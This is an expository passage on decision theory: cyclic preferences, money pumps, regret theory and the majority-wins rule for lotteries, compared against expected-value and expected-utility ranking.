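A benevolent dictator who wants to give his subjects what they would have voted for may also end up with cyclic choices. If each of the three rankings held by Condorcet's voters is shared by a third of his subjects, a majority will prefer programme A to B, B to C and C to A. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think that the fairness of majority rule can justify him in following it despite the cycle. They note that societies can hardly have preferences, so the cycle comes from the voting rule, and that by Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem every other way of combining rankings has drawbacks too.

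That may excuse the dictator, but he could still waste public money by following the majority. If each majority would accept a small tax to make the switch it wants, he could spend the money on replacing A with C, C with B and B with A. Citizens would then have the original programme and higher taxes, an outcome they would all have voted against. So even a dictator who cares only about what his subjects want has a reason to stop following the majority at some point.

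#### Regret

The most difficult cases involve feelings about the option one turned down. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three gambles that depend on the same event, which has three equally likely results:

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Gamble B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Gamble C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Each gamble gives the same prizes with the same probabilities. But suppose a man always compares what he won with what he would have won from the gamble he turned down, and he likes two chances to be $100 ahead more than he dislikes one chance to be $200 behind. He will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

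Bar-Hillel and Margalit claim that nobody can pump money from people in this position. Whether they are right about this man depends on what he would regret. Suppose he knows that he will be offered C for A, then B for C, and then A for B plus $1. If he regrets missing anything he could have had, he will compare his winnings with what all three gambles would have paid, whichever one he keeps. Each gamble does equally well in that comparison, because each is the others with the prizes moved round. He therefore has no reason to pay the dollar, and the pump fails.

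If he thinks only of the gamble he turned down most recently, he will pay for the last trade, because he would rather have A after turning down B than B after turning down A. He ends up with the gamble he started with and a dollar less, however the dice land. To defend this, he would have to say that having turned down B last instead of C was worth a dollar, which is hard to take seriously when he knew from the start that he could have had either.

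So regret can make cyclic choices from separate pairs of options reasonable, as long as the regret is part of what the person gets and covers everything he gave up. His preferences between the full results, including his feelings, may still be transitive, like Maurice's once we include cowardice in the description of his options.

Another of their examples doesn't allow this way out. You might gain $800 because some shares rose the day after you bought them, $900 because investments you rarely look at went up, or $1,000 because half of your shares in a company rose the day after you sold the other half. You may prefer the $800 to the $900 because you enjoy having bought at the right moment, and the $900 to the $1,000 because you would regret the sale. But you may prefer the $1,000 to the $800 because the extra $200 outweighs these feelings.

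Bar-Hillel and Margalit seem to be mistaken when they say that this cycle can't be exploited either, for much the same reason as with the runners. The bets on the runners could be ranked by value, so the bettor could stop at the best one. Here the three results already include the pleasure and the regret, and the preferences still form a cycle. It has the same structure as the candidate's, with feelings in place of academic rank. Nobody can sell you the experience of having bought shares yesterday, so you are safe in practice, but Gustafsson's argument never depended on how likely the offers are. A defender of these preferences would have to show that the offers are impossible, or answer the upfront pump in some other way.

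#### Pies

Blyth also applied his idea to desserts. Suppose someone's enjoyment of apple, blueberry and cherry pie varies, so that apple is usually tastier than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple. Blyth asked why this person shouldn't choose in a circle, as the bettor does with runners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit allow that people may aim for whatever they like, including a pie tastier than the one they left behind, but doubt that many people want this. Most of us would prefer a delicious pie when a slightly better one is available to a dreadful pie when the others are even worse.

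The bettor can ignore how far ahead his runner finishes because the prize is the same whatever the margin. Someone eating a pie has no fixed prize, and most of what she gets from it is how good it tastes.

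## What happens when an agent prefers whatever is more likely to pay more?

Under the majority-wins rule, an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y when the probability that X pays more than Y is greater than the probability that Y pays more than X. The rule is sensible for choosing bets where only winning pays, such as bets on a race. Here, though, the agent uses it to choose between lotteries over money, and she keeps whatever her lottery pays, however much the one she turned down would have paid. Blavatskyy (2006) gives a set of axioms for the rule in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*.

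### Pumping the three lotteries

Suppose an agent who follows this rule holds lottery A, which has a 2/3 chance of paying $4m and a 1/3 chance of paying $1m. An exploiter offers, for a $0.9m fee, to replace it with C, which has a 1/3 chance of paying $5m and a 2/3 chance of paying $2m. The lotteries are independent, so C has a 5/9 chance of paying more than A. When it does, it pays at least $1m more, which exceeds the fee, so she accepts. He then offers to replace C with B, which pays $3m for sure, and then B with A, for the same fee each time.

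| Swap | Chance that the new lottery pays more, even after the fee | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | 5/9 | $0.9m |
| C for B | 2/3 | $1.8m |
| B for A | 2/3 | $2.7m |

She has paid $2.7m and is back to holding lottery A. If A pays $4m, she is left with $1.3m, and if it pays $1m, she has lost $1.7m. A second round would cost another $2.7m, and she would then lose $1.4m even if A paid $4m.

The exploiter of the candidate with the three contracts had to assume that a strict preference would persist despite some small fee. Here the rule guarantees this, because the payouts of any two of these lotteries always differ by at least $1m, so a fee below $1m never changes which one pays more. If two lotteries could tie, even a one-cent fee would turn each tie into a loss and might reverse the preference.

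Her preferences also stay cyclic however much she owes. The fees she has already paid reduce the payoffs of both lotteries she is comparing equally, so they never change which one is more likely to pay more. The candidate, by contrast, would presumably stop caring about academic rank once he was poor enough.

Planning ahead doesn't protect her. In the upfront pump, she knows that if she refuses to pay the exploiter $0.9m to go away, she will end up taking B. So she compares B, which pays $3m, with A less $0.9m, which pays $3.1m two times in three. The second is more likely to pay more, so she pays the exploiter to keep A, which she already had. The ruinous version of this pump adds rounds of offers before the first one, and it works on her without limit.

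An exploiter needs lotteries with enough different payouts. Blavatskyy shows that the rule is transitive for independent lotteries with only three possible payouts between them. Four are enough for a cycle, as Brandl and Brandt (2017) show in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* with an example that leaves the prizes unspecified. In dollars, the options could be $2 for sure, a 2/5 chance of $4 (otherwise $1), and a 3/5 chance of $3 (otherwise $1). The sure $2 beats the $4 lottery with chance 3/5. The $4 lottery beats the $3 lottery with chance 10/25 and loses with chance 9/25. The $3 lottery beats the sure $2 with chance 3/5. Because the $4 and $3 lotteries can both pay $1, the exploiter must offer the swap between them for free, but he can still charge for the other two swaps.

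### Paying to swap identical chances

The rule does worse when the gambles depend on the same random event. In Bar-Hillel and Margalit's example of regret, three gambles pay $100, $200 and $300 in different orders on the same three equally likely results. Each gamble has the same chance of paying each amount, but A pays more than B on two of the three results, B pays more than C on two, and C pays more than A on two. An agent who follows the rule therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

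The smallest lead is now $100, so the agent will pay any fee below that for each swap. If she starts with A and pays $99 each to swap to C, then to B, then back to A, she spends $297. Gamble A then leaves her $197 down, $97 down or $3 up. Without the trades, she would have gained at least $100.

Her very first swap is already a mistake by a standard that most theories of choice accept. Lottery X *stochastically dominates* lottery Y if, for every amount of money, X is at least as likely as Y to pay that much or more, and for some amount X is more likely to do so. An agent who cares only about money should then prefer X. This is what she does instead:

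| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives up gamble A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| She takes gamble C less $99 | $101 | $201 | $1 |
| Change | +$1 | +$1 | −$299 |

Gamble A pays $100, $200 or $300, and the other gamble pays $1, $101 or $201, with each payout equally likely. A stochastically dominates the other gamble because its lowest, middle and highest payouts are each larger. But an agent who prefers whatever is more likely to pay more gives up A, because the other gamble pays $1 more in two of the three outcomes and $299 less in the third.

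If she wants only money, it is hard to see why rearranging the same three amounts should be worth $99 to her. She could defend the swap by saying she cares which amount comes with which result, perhaps because she would regret missing a better payout. But then she cares about something besides money, and avoiding that regret would have to matter a great deal to her to justify this trade.

The decision theorist Fishburn, who thought the usual aversion to cyclic preferences was unjustified, illustrates them with four options and four equally likely states. The first option pays $10,000, $9,000, $8,000 and $7,000, and each of the others starts one place further along the same list, wrapping around at the end. Each option pays $1,000 more than the next in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth, so an agent following the majority-wins rule prefers it. The last option beats the first in the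 same way, so the agent could pay almost $4,000 in swaps and end up with the option it started with. With a hundred options and a hundred states, each swap would improve the payoff in 99 of the states.

#### Why independent lotteries are different

When the lotteries are independent, the majority-wins rule never picks a stochastically dominated lottery in a single pairwise choice. Suppose X dominates Y. Two independent copies of Y are equally likely to beat each other. If X replaces one copy, then whatever amount the other copy pays, X is at least as likely to beat it as the replaced copy was, and no more likely to lose to it. For some amounts X does strictly better, so X beats Y more often than it loses to Y.

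This protection against choosing dominated lotteries applies only to single choices. At each swap in the $2.7m pump, the lottery the agent gave up did not dominate the one she took. But the three swaps left her with A minus $2.7m, which A dominates.

### Ignoring how much is at stake

The rule can also lead to terrible choices when there is no cycle and no exploiter. Suppose the agent can either keep her money or accept a lottery with a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $1m. She accepts because she is more likely to win than lose, even though she loses almost $490,000 on average.

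She also ignores how large a good prize is. Blavatskyy points out that someone who follows the rule is indifferent between a middling prize for sure and an even chance of a better or a worse one. She would therefore be indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a coin toss for $1,001 or nothing, and she would still be indifferent if the coin toss were for $1m or nothing. Hardly anyone would be indifferent in both cases, whatever their attitude to risk.

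Blavatskyy suggests that the rule is a rule of thumb that applies only to some problems, for example where lotteries have equal or similar expected values. That restriction would exclude the $1m gamble and fees of $0.9m, but it wouldn't stop the pump. Lotteries A, B and C all have an expected value of $3m, so if the exploiter charges $1,000 a swap, the agent is choosing between lotteries whose expected values differ by only $1,000. After a thousand rounds of three swaps, she has paid $3m.

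### One formula for several rules

The majority-wins rule belongs to a family of rules that compare lotteries payout by payout. Suppose X pays x₁, x₂ and so on in different states, Y pays y₁, y₂ and so on in the same states, and the states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The agent prefers X to Y when

p₁f(x₁, y₁) + p₂f(x₂, y₂) + … + pₙf(xₙ, yₙ) > 0.

Here f(x, y) measures how strongly a state in which X pays x and Y pays y counts in favour of X. The only requirement so far is that f(x, y) = −f(y, x), so that whatever favours one lottery counts equally against the other. For independent lotteries, we treat every possible pair of payouts as a state and multiply the probabilities of the two payouts to get the probability of that state, as with the nine pairs of faces on the dice.

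If f(x, y) is the difference in utility, u(x) − u(y), the sum is the expected utility of X minus that of Y. The formula is then expected utility theory, and cycles are impossible. If f(x, y) is 1 when x is larger, −1 when y is larger and 0 when they are equal, the formula is the majority-wins rule, because the sum is the chance that X pays more minus the chance that Y does.

Regret theory uses the formula with other choices of f. David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed the theory in 1982. *Regret in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2018) describes a version in which f(x, y) represents how someone feels about getting x when she would have got y by choosing differently. She feels elation if x is larger and regret if y is larger, and the feeling grows with the difference between them.

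How it grows decides which way she chooses. Gamble A is $100 ahead of gamble B on two results and $200 behind on the third, so we need to compare two leads of $100 with one of $200:

| What f does with a lead | Two leads of $100 | One lead of $200 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 1 (majority-wins) | 2 | 1 | A over B |
| Takes its square root | 20 | about 14 | A over B |
| Takes the amount itself (expected value) | 200 | 200 | Indifferent |
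| Squares it | 20,000 | 40,000 | B over A |

The square-root rule lies between expected value and majority-wins. But regret theorists often assume *regret aversion*, which means one large gap counts for more than the two smaller gaps that make it up combined, as when f squares the lead. Regret-averse agents and the majority-wins rule are therefore on opposite sides of expected value. Blavatskyy notes that the majority-wins rule always violates regret aversion.

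Regret-averse agents can also have cyclic preferences, but in the opposite direction. The agent who squares leads prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. An exploiter can charge her up to $24 a swap to go from A to B, then to C, then back to A. (At $24, B leads A by $176 on one result and trails by $124 on the other two, and 176² is still slightly more than twice 124².) She is harder to exploit than the follower of the majority-wins rule, who would pay $99 a swap, because she gives some weight to the size of the fee.

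The same agent's preferences among the three independent lotteries don't form a cycle. She ranks C first, B second and A third, because C's rare $5m counts for so much. So the formula allows cycles but doesn't produce one in every set of options.

Bikhchandani and Segal cite their earlier proof that, for same-state lotteries, preferences based on regret must obey expected utility theory if they are transitive, so even a slight departure from the theory makes such preferences intransitive. They also prove that under the formula above, an agent with even one cycle has cycles close to every lottery.

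If the agent cycles among the three gambles, it also cycles among lotteries that nearly always pay $1m. Suppose three new lotteries each pay $1m on 97 tickets out of 100 and copy a different one of the gambles on the other three tickets. The new lotteries all pay the same on the 97 tickets, so f is zero there and the agent's preferences depend only on the other three. Adding more tickets that pay $1m brings the lotteries as close to a sure $1m as one likes.

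Bikhchandani and Segal find it plausible that the difference between $8 and nothing feels larger than the difference between $8 and $4 plus the difference between $4 and nothing, because people may not notice small gaps. The idea is less convincing with thousands of dollars, where no gap is negligible. They therefore give a more general model, which drops the weighted sum and allows preferences to cycle among lotteries that are close together while remaining transitive among those that are far apart.

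### What the axioms keep and give up

Fishburn developed the formula for independent lotteries in the 1980s, and named the theory "skew-symmetric bilinear" utility. "Skew-symmetric" refers to the requirement that f(x, y) = −f(y, x), and "bilinear" to the way the probabilities of both lotteries enter the sum. Brandl and Brandt show that an agent's preferences fit it exactly when they satisfy three conditions:

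1. Continuity: a strict preference survives any small enough change in the probabilities.
2. Convexity: if she prefers X to both Y and Z, she prefers X to any lottery that gives her Y or Z by chance, and if she prefers both to X, she prefers such a lottery to X. The same holds when "ranks at least as high as" replaces "prefers".
3. Symmetry: a technical condition on her indifferences. Fishburn explained it as the idea that X is preferred to Y exactly as strongly as Y is dispreferred to X, and he wasn't sure whether this was a testable claim or only a convention.

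The conditions are modest and don't include transitivity or independence. Adding transitivity gives a theory slightly more general than expected utility theory, in which each outcome has a weight as well as a utility. If we add independence as well, we get expected utility theory.

An agent who follows the majority-wins rule can violate independence. She prefers $2m for sure to a 49% chance of $3m. Suppose each option is now replaced by a 90% chance of $3m and a 10% chance of the original option. The first becomes a 90% chance of $3m and a 10% chance of $2m, and the second becomes a 94.9% chance of $3m and a 5.1% chance of nothing. The second now has about a 9.5% chance of paying more than the first and a 5.1% chance of paying less, so she switches to it.

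Blavatskyy derives the majority-wins rule from the general formula by adding an axiom he calls "fanning-in". Someone who satisfies it hardly distinguishes a small chance of the worst prize from an equal chance of a middling one when the best prize is almost certain. He admits it is arguably the least appealing of his axioms. Suppose one lottery has a 99% chance of paying $1m and otherwise pays nothing, while another has a 98.9% chance of paying $1m and otherwise pays $999,999. The first has a 1.089% chance of paying more than the second, and the second has a 1% chance of paying more than the first. Someone who follows the majority-wins rule therefore picks the first, accepting a 1% risk of getting nothing in return for a 0.1-percentage-point higher chance of getting $1m instead of $999,999.

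The axioms show that the rule is coherent, in the sense that it follows from a few general principles, but one of those principles is about as hard to believe as the rule itself. John Pratt made a similar point in 1972 in reply to Colin Blyth, who had used the majority-wins rule to cast doubt on transitivity. As Bar-Hillel and Margalit report, Pratt thought that when a criterion of choice conflicts with an axiom like transitivity, we should reject the criterion. Bar-Hillel and Margalit side with Blyth, because people have a right to pursue whatever they want. That defends the rule for someone who wants above all to have picked the winner, but not for someone who adopted it as a way to make money.

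#### An argument from voting

Brandl and Brandt are interested in the majority-wins rule for a quite different reason. They ask how a group can fairly combine its members' preferences over lotteries. They require the method to treat all members alike, to respect unanimous preferences, and to make the group's preferences over any set of alternatives and their mixtures depend only on members' preferences within that set.

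Adding up utilities fails the last requirement. Suppose two people give three alternatives utilities between 0 and 1. The first person gives them 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. The first alternative beats the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first person had given the second alternative 1/2, the second alternative would have won by 3/2 to 4/3, although neither person would have changed their mind about which of the two was better.

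Brandl and Brandt prove that, with at least four alternatives and a wide enough range of possible opinions, the three requirements can be met only if each member compares lotteries by the majority-wins rule, which ignores how strongly members feel. That counts in the rule's favour as a way to treat voters, since there is no obvious common scale for how strongly different people feel. A single agent choosing between sums of money doesn't have that problem. She can tell that losing $1m is worse than losing $1, and the argument gives her no reason to ignore the difference.

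#### Transitive thinking in an intransitive world

Fishburn gave a more general defence of intransitive preferences. In *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, a survey of models of such preferences, Fishburn (1991) complained that the money pump "applies transitive thinking" to "an intransitive world". He wrote that he had long ago "ceased to understand why it should be a cornerstone" of theories of rational choice. In a passage that Brandl and Brandt quote, he compared rejecting intransitive preferences because they are awkward to rejecting non-Euclidean geometry in physics for the sake of Newton's simpler mechanics.

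The comparison is a good reply to anyone who insists on transitivity merely because it makes the mathematics easier. But physicists adopted the new geometry because it fitted their measurements better. A theory that allows cyclic preferences may likewise fit people's choices better, though that wouldn't settle whether those choices serve them well.

As for the complaint about the pump, Brandl and Brandt take the "transitive thinking" to be the use of money, which comes in larger and smaller amounts. The candidate could perhaps object to measuring his career in dollars, but an agent who follows the majority-wins rule can't object to the use of money, because her rule is about which lottery pays more dollars. Her rule also directly implies that the pump has harmed her, since lottery A always pays more than the same lottery less $2.7m. Even if separate draws settled the two, A would pay more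 seven times in nine. This takes only one comparison, so it doesn't rely on transitivity.

The comparison between the first lottery and the last matters more than the others because the agent is paid only by the lottery she ends up with. She never collects on C or B, which she held briefly and paid to give up. So it isn't enough for a defender to answer that this is just one comparison among several and that each swap was an improvement by the same rule.

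Defenders have a better reply if they specify how an agent should choose among more than two options. Loomes and Sugden did this in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, where they extended their theory to larger sets of options and showed that an agent who follows the extended theory won't cycle forever or be pumped into bankruptcy. This answers the worst version of the threat, but Gustafsson's argument requires only that the agent pay a single fee for something she could have kept for free.

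## Does ranking options by expected value prevent exploitation?

The agent who paid $2.7m to get lottery A back considered only which lottery was more likely to pay more, and ignored how much more. The obvious reply is that she should rank options by their average payout instead. If Efron's dice pay a dollar for each point rolled, this puts the 6–2 die first and the 4–0 die last, with the other two tied in between.

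An exploiter can still charge her for some trades. If she holds the 4–0 die, she will pay up to 33 cents to exchange it for the 3 die, which is the difference between their averages, and up to another 33 cents to exchange that for the 6–2 die. But she will go back to the 4–0 die only if he pays her at least 67 cents, so he can't profit from the full cycle of trades.

### Adding up the fees

The same holds for any set of lotteries with finite expected values. Suppose an agent trades lottery X₀ for X₁, then X₁ for X₂, and so on up to Xₙ, and pays fees f₁, f₂, …, fₙ. Write E(X) for the expected value of X. She accepts a trade only if it raises her expected value by at least the fee:

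f₁ ≤ E(X₁) − E(X₀)

f₂ ≤ E(X₂) − E(X₁), and so on.

When we add these up, every expected value cancels except the first and the last:

f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ ≤ E(Xₙ) − E(X₀).

If she ends with the lottery she started with, the right-hand side is zero, so her fees can't add up to more than zero. If she paid for some trades, she must have received at least as much for others.

An agent who ranks options by expected value is also safe from the upfront pump. The candidate paid the dean $20 because he expected to end up with B otherwise, and he liked B less than A⁻. At the last offer, the agent will keep A or trade it for something worth at least as much. She knows this at the previous offer, so there too she will end up with at least the value of A, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier offer. Paying would leave her with A less $20, so she refuses.

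The proof uses the agent's own probabilities, and it works even if they are wrong, as long as they obey the laws of probability and stay the same from trade to trade. Wrong probabilities expose her to a different kind of loss. If she thinks the 6–2 die shows a 6 half the time, she values it at $4 and will pay up to $1 to get it in exchange for the 3 die. The exchange is worth only 33 cents on average, so a seller who knows the true odds can charge her $1 and make an average of 67 cents. She lacks information, like the owner who sells a valuable painting cheaply, but that doesn't make her preferences irrational.

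### Other rankings that escape the same pump

The proof requires only that each lottery have a single number that falls by the amount of any fee, so the number need not be an average like E(X). It could be the worst payout, the best payout, or the median. The agent has at least an even chance of getting the median payout or more, and at least an even chance of getting the median payout or less.

| Ranked by | A | B | C | Order |
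|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $3m | $3m | $3m | All equal |
| Median | $4m | $3m | $2m | A, B, C |
| Worst payout | $1m | $3m | $2m | B, C, A |
| Best payout | $4m | $3m | $5m | C, A, B |

The last three orders are those of Condorcet's three voters. An agent who sticks to any one of them is safe from the cycle pump, but one who prefers whichever lottery is ahead on two of the three measures has cyclic preferences.

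So the protection comes from transitivity. *Money pumping*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the general proof in a few lines. To profit while returning an agent to exactly what it held, an exploiter needs a chain of options that ends where it began. The agent must never rank an option below the one it replaces, and must rank at least one option above the one it replaces. Transitive preferences rule out such a chain.

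Safety from this pump is therefore a weak reason to adopt a rule. An agent who ranks options by their worst payout will sell a ticket with a 99% chance of $5m for one cent, because the ticket might pay nothing. Nobody has pumped her, since she hasn't paid for something she could have kept for free, but the buyer gains about $4.95m on average.

### A pump with a draw in the middle

*Money pumping* also describes a "weak pump", in which a random draw takes place between the trades. The agent ends up with what she would have had without trading, minus a fee. Transitivity doesn't prevent this, so she also needs to satisfy independence, the axiom that her preference between two options shouldn't change when each is mixed with the same third option at the same probability.

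An agent who ranks lotteries by their median violates independence. She prefers lottery A, whose median is $4m, to lottery B, which pays $3m for certain. Suppose she has only a 60% chance of getting to play, and otherwise gets nothing. B now pays $3m with a 60% chance, so its median is still $3m. A now pays $4m with a 40% chance, $1m with a 20% chance and nothing with a 40% chance, so its median is only $1m. She therefore now prefers B.

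Gustafsson gives a money pump for preferences that reverse in this way. With these numbers, the agent starts with diluted B, and the exploiter offers to leave her alone for $1m. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and, if it gives her B, offer to replace it with A. She knows that she would accept, so refusing now amounts to choosing diluted A, which has a median of $1m. Paying leaves her with diluted B less $1m, which has a median of $2m. So she pays $1m, although she could have kept diluted B for free by turning down both offers.

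The same money pump works against the more appealing preferences used in the usual case against independence. Someone might prefer $1m for sure to a half chance of $3m, but reverse her preference when the probabilities of both prizes are reduced by the same factor. If she holds the reduced chance of $3m in the form of two draws, she would swap it for $1m after winning the first. Before the first draw she prefers to keep her chance of $3m, so she will pay a little to stop anyone offering her that swap.

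A defender could say that she has bought relief from uncertainty. In the discussion under *Money pumping*, its author allows that such a trade can be described as a service, and adds that people tend to feel served at the time and pumped afterwards. She could also resolve to turn down the later offer. Resolute choice is easier to defend for her than for the candidate, because she has a plan she prefers to the alternatives, while he had no favourite contract to aim for. Gustafsson would still object that the plan gives her no reason to refuse the offer once she has won the first draw.

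Expected utility theory satisfies independence, so an agent who follows it never faces this problem. A plan's expected utility is the average of its branches' utilities, weighted by probability, so improving one branch can't make the whole plan worse. This holds both for a cautious agent who ranks B above A and C and for one who ranks all three equally. These pumps therefore give no reason to value every dollar equally.

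The agent who ranks by worst payout escapes even the pump with a draw. Adding a chance of nothing to two lotteries gives both the same worst payout, so her preference between them becomes indifference and never reverses. To rule out cases like hers, Gustafsson assumes that an agent prefers a chance of a prize to the same chance of a slightly worse prize. This assumption is hard to deny, but ranking by worst payout violates it.

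### Judging bets one at a time

Expected value has one practical advantage over other kinds of expected utility. The average of a total is the sum of the averages, even when the bets are related. So an agent who cares only about expected value can take the best option in each choice, ignore all her other choices, and still end up with the best combination.

A cautious agent can't safely judge bets one at a time. Suppose one bet pays $110 if a coin lands heads and costs $100 if it lands tails, and a second bet on the same toss does the reverse. She may sensibly turn down either bet by itself, but if she turns down both, she gives up a certain $10.

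Separate tosses don't solve the problem. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of what she wins, and she judges each of these choices by itself:

1. $26 for sure, or a coin toss for $100 or nothing. (She takes the $26, because its square root is 5.1 and the toss averages 5.)
2. $348 for sure, or another coin toss for $300 or $400. (She takes the toss, by a hair.)

Together, her choices give her an even chance of $326 or $426. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of $348 or $448, which is $22 more either way.

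She went wrong because she was much more cautious about the first toss than about the second, although the second is just the first with $300 added. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that anyone who judges choices separately, and whose caution about a gamble changes when every payout rises by the same amount, will pick a stochastically dominated combination in some pair of independent choices. Someone whose caution never changes in this way avoids dominated combinations when the bets are independent, but only someone who ranks by expected value also avoids them when the bets are related.

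Rabin and Weizsäcker also tested people with an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants chose between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of £10, and between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. With real money at stake, 28% took the sure gain and the risky loss, which is exactly 10p worse than the opposite pair of choices, whatever happens. When the experimenters instead listed the four combinations, nobody in the laboratory chose that one.

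So the fault lies in treating the choices separately, and a cautious agent could avoid it by considering all her bets together. Nobody can do that for a lifetime of bets. But when a bet is small compared with a person's wealth, each dollar at stake is worth about the same to her, so ranking by expected value is a good shortcut.

### Ties that cost nothing

Lotteries A, B and C all have an expected value of $3m, so an agent who ranks by expected value alone is indifferent between them, though she may want a way to break the tie. In a blog post, *Value functions lead to non-transitive preferences*, MacIver argued for the majority-wins rule and anticipated the objection that expected value should come first. He replied that even if expected value came first and the majority-wins rule only settled ties, the preferences would still be circular. He later added a note saying he had become less sure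 of his argument. An agent who broke ties this way would also have many circular preferences among Finkelstein and Thorp's 31 non-standard dice, which all have the same average.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and all three have equal expected value. She will trade around the cycle for free. But if an exploiter asks for one cent to replace B with A, she refuses, because A minus a cent has a lower expected value than B. She would refuse even a one-in-a-million chance of losing a cent. She also won't pay to avoid later offers, so the upfront money pump fails at the first step.

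Her preferences violate the willingness-to-pay premise. Gustafsson defended the premise by saying that every strict preference has some margin, but her preference for A over B has no margin in money, so she would not pay even a tiny amount to get A instead of B. The preference matters only when the options are equal in money, just as the second letter of a word matters in alphabetical order only when the first letters are the same.

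These preferences don't seem to harm her. A lottery that stochastically dominates another has a higher expected value, so she never reaches the tie-break between them and never picks the dominated one. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, an online post, describes a similar agent, who won't accept even the smallest chance of paying that anyone could physically arrange. The post concludes that this agent is almost indistinguishable from one who is indifferent between the three options. A defender of the premise might agree and call her tie-break a habit, not a preference. But she follows it every time she has the choice, and the only reason to deny that it is a preference seems to be that she won't pay for it.

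Her safety also depends on what else she cares about. Suppose she prefers blue tickets to white ones, though never enough to give up a cent, and that she will accept a white ticket to get the lottery that is more likely to pay more. If she starts with A on a blue ticket, an exploiter could trade her C for A, then B for C, both on blue tickets, and finally A for B on a white one. She would end up with A again, but on a white ticket instead of a blue one. So the premise holds when what she loses matters to her as little as the tie-break does.

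### One roll or a hundred

Since many rankings escape the cycle pump, expected value needs some other support. People often say that it gives better results in the long run, and Efron's dice illustrate this. On a single roll, the 3 die beats the 6–2 die two times in three. With two rolls each, the 6–2 die is more likely to have the larger total. The 3 die totals 6, while the 6–2 die totals at least 8 if it shows at least one 6, which has a chance of 5/9. Over 100 rolls, the 3 die totals 300. The 6–2 die totals 200 plus 4 for every 6, so it needs at least 26 sixes to win. It averages about 33 sixes and has the larger total about 95% of the time.

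An agent who follows the majority-wins rule would therefore choose the 3 die when choosing separately for each of a hundred rolls, but the 6–2 die when making one choice for all hundred. When the averages are equal, repetition mostly removes the advantage of the option more likely to win a single draw. For example, lottery A pays more than B two times in three, but over 100 draws its total is larger only about 52% of the time.

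This is a good reason to rank by expected value when someone faces many independent bets of similar size and cares about the total. It is a much weaker reason when she will play a lottery only once. Someone who can choose A, B or C once in her life has no later draws to make up for getting $1m instead of $4m, and she may reasonably take the certain $3m. The results of the many different bets in a lifetime also tend to average out, but not if one bet is larger than all the rest together.

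The long-run argument also relies on the majority-wins rule it was supposed to replace, now applied to totals. It favours the 6–2 die because that die will very probably finish ahead. Over 100 rolls, this rule agrees with expected value because the payouts add up, but the two can disagree when the results are multiplied together.

#### Staking everything

Suppose an agent with $1,000 can make ten even-money bets in a row, each with a 60% chance of winning, and may stake as much as she has. Every dollar staked gains 20 cents on average, so if she ranks by expected value she stakes everything each time. Her expected wealth after ten bets is

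$1,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $6,190.

But her chance of winning all ten bets is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. She ends with $1,024,000 if she wins them all and nothing if she loses any. Each additional bet raises both her expected wealth and her chance of ruin.

If she staked a fifth of her wealth each time instead, she would have about $1,223 after six wins and four losses, the most likely result. An agent would choose this stake if each doubling of her wealth were worth the same to her. She would be following expected utility theory, so she would be just as safe from money pumps as the agent who stakes everything. She would also end up richer than that agent 99.4% of the time.

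Nobody has money-pumped the ruined agent, because every bet had positive expected value for her and the other side risked owing her a fortune. If she values the millionth dollar as much as the first, she has no reason to regret her policy. But few people value money this way, and the proof that those who do can't be led through a cycle of trades to a sure loss is no reason to adopt their values.

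### Prizes without a limit

The expected values in the proof cancel only if they are finite. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe two lottery tickets whose expected values don't cancel. Ticket P pays $1 with chance 1/8, $2 with chance 7/32 and $4 with chance 21/128. After that, each time the prize doubles, its chance falls by only a quarter. Each prize adds more to the expected value than the one before, so the expected value is infinite.

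The seller offers to swap the buyer's ticket P for ticket Q if he pays one cent. Q will pay twice as much as P with chance 3/7 and half as much with chance 4/7, except that it pays $2 if P pays $1. Whatever P pays, Q pays more on average. If P pays $8, for example, Q pays $16 or $4, and averages about $9.14. So the buyer accepts. But the chances are the same in the other direction, so whatever Q pays, P pays more on average. He pays another cent to swap Q for P, and has now paid two cents for the ticket he started with.

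This couldn't happen with finite averages, because P's average would have to be both below and above Q's. The buyer could say that he is indifferent because both averages are infinite. But P less a million dollars also has an infinite average, so on that view he has no reason to refuse to pay a million dollars for nothing.

Planning ahead doesn't help either. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine an agent called Lin who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the ticket pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the ticket's expected value, so the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, although it is certain to pay only a finite one.

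The owner of another such ticket plans to visit Lin, tell her what her ticket pays, and then offer his unplayed ticket in exchange for hers and $100. She will accept whatever the result. But neither ticket has a result yet, and for now she prefers her own ticket less $50 to his less $100. So if he offers to cancel the meeting for $50, she pays, even though she could have met him, refused the trade, and kept her ticket for free. This is another upfront pump, even though Lin's preferences contain no cycle.

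No real seller could honour such a ticket. If he could pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, the St. Petersburg gamble would have an expected value of only $41. But someone who uses money pumps to judge preferences can't rely much on this limit, because they have already said that it doesn't matter how rare exploiters are. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts independence because of money pumps has almost the same reason to reject Lin's preferences.

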